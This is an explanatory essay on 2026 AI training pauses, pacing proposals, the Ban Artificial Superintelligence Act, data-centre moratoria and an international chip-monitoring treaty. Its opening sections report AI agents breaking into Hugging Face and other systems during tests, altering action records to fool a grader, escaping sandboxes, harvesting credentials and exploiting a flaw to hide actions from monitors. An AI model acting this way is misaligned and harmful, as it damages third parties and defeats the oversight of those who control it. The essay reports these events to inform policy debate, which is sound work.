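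OpenAI says that if it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This promise does not depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI had to act on it in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work twice in the second half of 2026:

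| | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | After two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into real systems during tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training | The training environments after several weeks |
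| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Customers' use of released models | 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and sales | Planned for January 2027 |

In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks and reward successful attempts, so it gets better at whatever earns the reward. OpenAI runs these attempts in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate the model's code from the outside world. But it let models download software packages through an internal service that many sandboxes shared, and agents began using this service to leave each other messages. Most of what followed was the work of one of several research models that OpenAI had begun training in May and June and did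 not intend to release.

In July, OpenAI tested its agents' ability to exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them on the test. They then altered the records of their actions to fool the automated grader. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which it does not name. The model was still in development and no customer had used it, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented any of this.

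OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case what else could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while it strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring.

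A second concern then kept some work on hold for longer. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Many experiments with Astra had to wait until engineers had moved them into more secure environments, starting with safety research. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones. It restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

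OpenAI kept some of the new precautions after work resumed. Its monitoring now takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This small-scale, conditional commitment may be more useful than a promise about some future model because it specifies who has to act and when.

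Anthropic found similar problems in its own tests. The company disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One of them found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials and changed the system's settings. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

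### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's new defences failed within weeks. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company halted training of its most capable models. Late that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

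The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and reported that no route to the internet was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing, which is a fairly modest assurance.

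OpenAI publicly described the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

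### Anthropic's delayed model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. He said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

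He also acknowledged that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. This is a small example of the overhang, since Anthropic's researchers can test ideas on small models until January and then use the best of them in the large run.

Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work.

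Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining begin. The company had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would be legally risky, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed. Tech Trenches is also right that customers hardly noticed. Anthropic released new models on 9 November and went public ten days later.

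### Between racing and stopping

In July, employees of AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* quotes the request and argues against it. In August, thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* observed that news of the Hugging Face attack had since alarmed many of the people discussing when to use such tools.

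Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

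He proposed three steps. First, laboratories would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with China, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. President Trump rejected the whole approach.

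In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the passage, which Common Dreams (2026) quotes, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

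All three are reasons for not wanting a pause, and none shows that a pause is impossible. The first applies only if some countries don't pause. Amodei put a full pause at the top of his list of possible agreements with China, so he can't think it is impossible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone relevant joined it. Thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or would realise in time if it could not.

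The benefits of AI are the strongest of Amodei's reasons. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that too much regulation does minuscule harm compared with too little, and that people who stopped AI would be unlikely to forget to restart it. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case they never get warm again. She is probably right that a stop would not last forever. But American utilities started almost no reactors for 35 years, and the supersonic ban has lasted over fifty, so a stop could easily last too long for people who are already sick.

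### The law that Amodei wants

Amodei wants Congress to impose rules on all frontier developers, because voluntary measures cannot bind the unwilling. He proposes five:

- Companies assess the risks before each frontier training run and before they use a new model internally, and they publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine new models and can block a release.
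- Independent evaluators work inside the companies, much as supervisors work inside banks.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Companies must reach set standards of safety before they advance their models further.

States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

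He calls the waiting period a speed limit. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year of models that each help build the next, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow 26. A 60- or 90-day wait would therefore rule out a runaway chain of successors within a few weeks, but it would not limit how much better each model is than the last. That is why Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety group CivAI, told reporters that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

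A waiting period is at least easier to check than a rate of progress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objected to Amodei's September plan on the grounds that nobody had built a way to measure the speed of self-improvement. Evaluators inside a company could see whether its researchers were using a new model during the waiting period. The exemption for safety research in Anthropic's version of the rule would be harder to check, since a model that helps engineers test and fix AI systems may also help them build better ones. Thezvi adds that the companies are already giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

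Other critics doubt that Anthropic would support such a law if Congress took it up. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, think regulators cannot judge models one at a time because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They fear companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence instead.

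Other opponents think Amodei wants too much control. The American Conservative argues his rules would create a cartel, because new companies could not afford to comply. This is a real danger with the assessments and audits, which cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. But a company that expected to stay ahead would have little selfish reason to ask for the waiting period. Amodei says leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of two or three months would take away much of what the leader gains from having the best model.

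A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal and Amodei's both assume that companies will keep building more capable systems. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, rejects that assumption in Common Dreams and wants companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates an agreement with China.

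### Who decides when a pause ends

OpenAI halted valuable work twice in one summer and autumn, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and remained one of the leading developers. This refutes the crudest argument from competition, that no company can ever stop without losing its position. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning after it announced its delay, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. These sacrifices were small, however. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to less than four weeks, compared with the six months that the signatories wanted in 2023. Google kept releasing new models during Anthropic's delay, which is the longest.

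The companies also paused to solve a different problem from the one that worries people who want to halt AGI. Their sandboxes had leaked, their monitoring had gaps, or they wanted better security before the next large run. In each case they planned to fix the problem with more engineering and then train a more capable model. The pauses therefore do not show that either company would stop development permanently. Neither company has yet said that a planned model would be too dangerous to build even with its best possible safeguards.

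Berg and his colleagues also set the terms of their own moratorium, but they published them in advance, and a much larger group of scientists decided when it should end. OpenAI decided alone that its repairs were good enough, and so will Anthropic in January. Both might judge this well, but they would be doing so while their rivals were still training, and each extra week of caution would cost them money.

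The US government has already shown that it can override a company's decision to release a model. One Friday in June, the White House used export controls to shut down two Claude models that Anthropic had just released. The administration said that users could get around the safeguards on one of them. A week later, both models were still unavailable. Thezvi, in *AI #173*, thinks the order was a mistake because the supposed loophole was asking the model to fix faulty code, one of the main things people buy it for. Anthropic complied and sent staff to Washington to negotiate.

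## Bills to ban superintelligence and to halt data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, when Congress had done little to restrain AI developers. Sanders had announced the bill three weeks earlier, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In March he had introduced a separate bill to halt the building of AI data centres.

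### What the bill would ban and pause

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of the term. A system counts if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. Meeting either definition is enough, so a specialised system that could create and spread a lethal virus might count even if it were bad at everything else.

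A separate pause would cover "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. In the long run, most of the industry would therefore operate under a licensing scheme.

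The pause would apply at a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI. The open letter of 2023 objected only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Sanders and Casar's limit is stricter. But developers have since learned to train capable models with less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold, and it outperformed the original GPT-4 on most tests. Training such models would stay legal during the pause, as would most scientific AI. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of the threshold. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

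The pause has no end date, so its length would depend largely on the president in office. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the law that created it, but it mostly took over existing agencies. A department of AI would have to hire scarce specialists from the companies it regulated. A president who disliked the pause could hurry the appointments and write weak rules, while one who wanted AI development to stop could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

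Anyone who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

### Recognising superintelligence in advance

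The definition has already changed once. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This would have banned AGI, and arguably some models already on sale. The bill they introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains, which is still much broader than what most people mean by superintelligence. It would probably ban AGI in practice, since a system that could do all human intellectual work would also do most of it faster.

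What the bill would ban also depends on which humans it compares AI with. Chatbots already beat the average person at a large share of written tasks. If the comparison is with the leading expert in each field, a company could build much more capable systems before it broke the law.

Even a precise definition would be hard to apply to a system that nobody has built yet, and a company could commit the crime before it knew what its model could do. The second definition is especially hard to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. The bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system able to disempower humanity might prevent officials from destroying it, so the ban has to work before anyone finishes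 building one.

To address this, the sponsors would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Evaluators can test for such abilities now, but some of them are already common. Researchers have repeatedly found models deceiving people in tests, so a literal reading of the ban could cover much of what companies sell, and the department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

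Lists of features are also easy to evade. The federal assault-weapons ban of 1994 defined many of the guns it covered by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers sold nearly identical rifles without them. An AI developer could likewise train a model not to show a forbidden ability in tests while leaving the ability largely intact. Officials would probably end up relying on how much computing a company plans to use and what it says it is trying to build, because they can check both beforehand.

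### The case for the bill

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for bans on superintelligence, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A warning shot is useful only if people survive it and act on it, and supporters of the bill think there have been enough already.

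*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover, and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It also quotes all three companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and claims that none has taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". That claim was too harsh even at the time, since OpenAI had just halted some of its training for two weeks. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and Casar complains that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

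Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These employees know the technology well, and they are asking Congress to outlaw their employers' most ambitious plans. Their support doesn't show that they are right, and most of their colleagues have not joined them.

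### The case against it

President Trump supports developing superintelligence. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the United Nations that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States leads China "by a lot". He seems to have been using the word loosely, since he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

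These last two claims support different conclusions about a pause. If the American lead is large, the country can pause for a while without losing it, but if the lead is small, a pause could give China the advantage. That would be a serious drawback if a superintelligence obeyed whoever built it, but Sanders and Casar doubt that it would obey anyone.

Industry leaders object mainly to slowing down alone. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Amodei said much the same about a slowdown. The bill would meet this condition within the United States by binding every company there at once. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would start without waiting for them. Sanders compares the task to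 Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, but the comparison doesn't quite support his bill, because the two countries destroyed their missiles together, under inspection.

Other critics share the sponsors' worry and want something milder. The Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Several milder measures already exist or are before Congress:

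| Measure | What developers would have to do | Who decides whether a system is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| White House order, June 2026 | Nothing; they may share models with the government before release | The developer |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing; a federal agency would publish guidelines on the safe use of AI agents | The developer |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to federal tests | Mostly the developer and Congress, using the test results |
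| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop training at 10²⁵ operations, then obtain a charter and approval | The new department, within a permanent ban |

The testing bill is the most serious of the alternatives. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have to set up the tests within 90 days, and developers that refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The largest developers could afford that, even though it comes to at least $365 million a year. A major advantage of testing is that officials would learn what models can do before deciding what to forbid. But testing happens after training, and it can itself be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

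Some opponents, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, don't think superintelligence is coming. She thinks the danger comes from the people who control AI. Someone who agrees with her would want laws on surveillance and automated weapons, and would see a ban on superintelligence as a distraction.

### Its prospects in Congress

The bill was unlikely to pass from the start, because Republicans controlled both chambers and had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. Legislators in Britain have also proposed a ban, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working on similar bans in other countries.

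After the November elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass the ban, the pause and a national moratorium on data centres. Congress will almost certainly have to wait until 2027 to act, although Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona argued that it couldn't wait that long, as Common Dreams reports. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce theirs in January. Trump could veto any that pass, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

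### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. How many would support Sanders and Casar is much less clear, because pollsters have mostly asked about gentler measures:

| Pollster or sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Spring 2023, US adults | A six-month pause on some AI development, in several wordings | 58–61% in favour, 19–23% against |
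| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | The same pause, in more neutral words | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023, 1,001 US voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup | April–May 2025, just over 3,000 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it fast with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop fast |
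| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | What should happen with superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% fast development without regulation |

The first two polls are the best test of wording because they concern the same pause in the same spring. More neutral language lowered support by between seven and ten points. The third and fourth polls ask people to choose between slower and faster development. Hardly anyone chooses faster, but people who prefer slower development may not want it to stop.

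The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure is the closest to the subject of the bill, but it combines people who want superhuman AI never to exist with people who would accept it once it was safe. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and people from both groups could also sign its public statement of October 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed the statement, which calls for a prohibition that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it. Someone who signed it, or who chose the answer "not until it is proven safe", might still oppose a permanent ban.

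None of these questions mentions prison sentences, a delay to new medicines or the possibility that China might carry on. In the same Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Support for the bill would probably fall once its opponents raised these points. However, all five polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made people more willing to accept such drawbacks.

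### Moratoria on data centres

Senator Sanders's bill, which was referred to the Senate commerce committee on 25 March, would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). That law would have to cover safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards (Legisletter, *S. 4214*, 2026). A month after the referral, the bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had joined Sanders in announcing it, and an identical bill reached the House in June with Democratic co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) records no step on the House bill beyond its referral to committees.

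The moratorium's conditions are meant to satisfy people with many different complaints. The most common is probably about electricity prices. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and might use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. In the grid region run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states, power companies pay generators each year to guarantee that they will be available. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of these payments for 2025–26 to demand from data centres, and households pay part of that through their bills.

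Water is more of a local problem than a national one. The same laboratory estimated that data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly what American public water systems supply in half a day. But one large site can strain a small town's wells. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after a developer proposed a data centre near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. Neighbours also object to noise and the loss of farmland, and climate campaigners object to the gas that power stations burn to meet the new demand. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

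The other motive is fear of AI itself, which is prominent in the federal bill. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) opens with warnings from Musk and Amodei about lost jobs and dangerous power. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) also quotes the open letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025. But this alliance might work badly for people who fear superintelligence, because Congress could satisfy the other groups with cheaper electricity and cleaner power stations, add a weak chapter on safety, and end the moratorium.

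### How close this comes to degrowth

A moratorium on data centres is closer to degrowth, the planned reduction of energy and material use in rich economies, than a ban on superintelligence is, because it limits a physical input whatever the computing is for. It would block a new data centre for reading hospital scans as well as one for training a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would let developers build any number of data centres, as long as they ran only permitted systems.

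Hickel and Kallis would also recognise several of the motives, such as concern about climate and water and the belief that an industry is growing for its owners' benefit. They might well put AI data centres on their list of industries to shrink.

The moratorium still differs from degrowth because it would freeze one industry at its present size and leave the rest of the economy free to expand. A new steelworks could use the electricity that data centres did not, in which case total energy use would not fall. Many people who oppose a local data centre want lower electricity bills so that they can buy more of other things. The federal bill would also let construction resume once Congress had acted, whereas degrowth has no point at which rich economies start growing again.

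### Whether it would slow frontier training or move it

Local moratoria mostly move data centres elsewhere. Models don't have to be trained near their users, so a developer that one county turns away can try the next, or another country. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they were using about 7% of its electricity, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. In the meantime developers turned to Johor, just across the Malaysian border, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. The St. Charles moratorium could still protect residents' wells if the data centre is built elsewhere, but the move would delay superintelligence by perhaps a few months at most.

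Restrictions on electricity can have a similar effect. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. Such a pause puts pressure on developers that depend on the public grid, but those with enough money can build gas-fired generators beside their data centres, as some in Texas already do. They would then train the same models, possibly with more pollution.

A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. The Sanders bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Hardly any country has such laws, so American companies could not simply build in the Gulf states instead. If the government strictly enforced the export restrictions, the bill would slow the growth of computing in most of the world outside China, which makes its own chips.

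Even then, frontier training would be among the last activities affected. Existing data centres could keep running, and companies would choose what to run in them. A company that uses a quarter of its chips to train models and the rest to serve customers could double the share used for training by cutting customer service capacity by a third. Revenue would fall, but a company that expected its next model to be decisive might do it anyway. The limit would matter more over several years, since developers have relied on building ever larger data centres, though better methods would make up for part of the loss.

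A data-centre moratorium could still be useful alongside a pause on training because it would weaken the overhang objection. Companies with nowhere to put new chips would have much less reason to stockpile them, so AI capabilities would jump less when the pause ended. Sanders is asking Congress for both.

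## How an international halt to AI training would work

The Sanders and Casar bill would bind only companies in the United States, but a superintelligence built in another country could kill Americans just as easily. Several groups of researchers have therefore worked out how the United States and China could jointly halt AI training, and how each could check that the other had stopped. Most of these plans depend on controlling computer chips.

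### Why the plans target chips

To train a model, a large group of chips runs it on a batch of data, measures its errors, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to them, and adjusts the weights slightly. The chips then repeat this with the next batch. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of them have to work as one machine. Answering a customer's question, which is called inference, leaves the weights unchanged, and a much smaller group of chips can do it without waiting for the rest.

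A frontier training run is hard to hide. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who wants companies to stop immediately, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park.

Very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the main bottlenecks:

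| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Building the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML in the Netherlands |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them |
| Making the fast memory that feeds the processors | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Joining processor and memory in one package | Mostly TSMC, with no rival of similar scale |

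*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday) reports that a single ASML machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss.

A handful of governments could track every new AI chip or, if necessary, stop production. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. China has probably come closest to making everything needed for chips itself, but Fithian says China can build only the second-best type of chip-printing machine and still needs foreign parts.

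In this respect, AI chips are more like enriched uranium than anthrax. But many companies already own them and use them for ordinary business, so governments would have to deal with a large existing stock as well as new production.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that holds back superintelligence until people can build it safely.

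The draft would outlaw any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and be monitored by inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. It would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models.

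The coalition would gather chips into monitored sites. Outside these sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2023. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. By a rough calculation, the owner of 16 could secretly exceed the lower limit of 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to exceed the upper limit of 10²⁴.

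Governments would first have to find the chips that companies already own. They would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblower tips, surprise inspections and intelligence gathering. Registering only new chips, which would soon outnumber the old ones, would be much easier. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the world's total. Inspectors would also need continual physical access to the monitored sites, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant chips that can report how they are being used.

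A council of the United States and China would run the agreement and could later admit other powers. If a country cheated or refused to join, the members would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal", presumably including sabotage and air strikes, to disrupt its project. Such threats might work against a small state, but neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's data centres, so the main penalty for either would be that the other started racing again.

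The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Their conditions are sensible but vague, so governments could disagree about whether they had been met.

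They admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, cost industry a great deal, surrender the American lead, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that the current race is worse for freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which they doubt. It should appeal more to readers who are confident that superintelligence can be controlled, since they have the most reason to worry about who would control it.

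The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave in use. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the same assumption but adds that if somebody creates a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters that could run it. Given Astra's hacking ability, a halt agreed today might already need some of these controls.

### How better methods weaken a limit on computing

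A limit on computing holds back AI only until developers can get the same capability from less computing. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, which is 20 times the draft's upper limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If a model needs *G* times the limit and better methods divide that need by *r* each year, developers could match the model within the limit after ln *G* / ln *r* years. For GPT-4 that is ln 20 / ln 3, or about 2.7 years. If methods improved sixfold a year, perhaps because AI systems did much of the research, it would be about 1.7 years.

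The 2.7 years, counted from 2022, ended in 2025, so a developer could probably now train a model as good as the original GPT-4 without breaking the limit. DeepSeek had already come fairly close to doing this with V3 in 2024.

The frontier has since moved much further away. If each of Astra's 100,000 chips did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for about four months, OpenAI used roughly 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. This is how long each gap would take to close at different rates of progress:

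| Yearly improvement in methods | GPT-4 (20-fold gap, from 2022) | Astra (1,000-fold gap, from 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.4 years | 17 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 years | 3.9 years |

The estimate for Astra is crude, but an error of a factor of three would change the middle figure by only one year. A developer could then legally train a model like Astra in the early 2030s, and a halt meant to last decades would have failed. Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would eventually have to monitor people's home computers.

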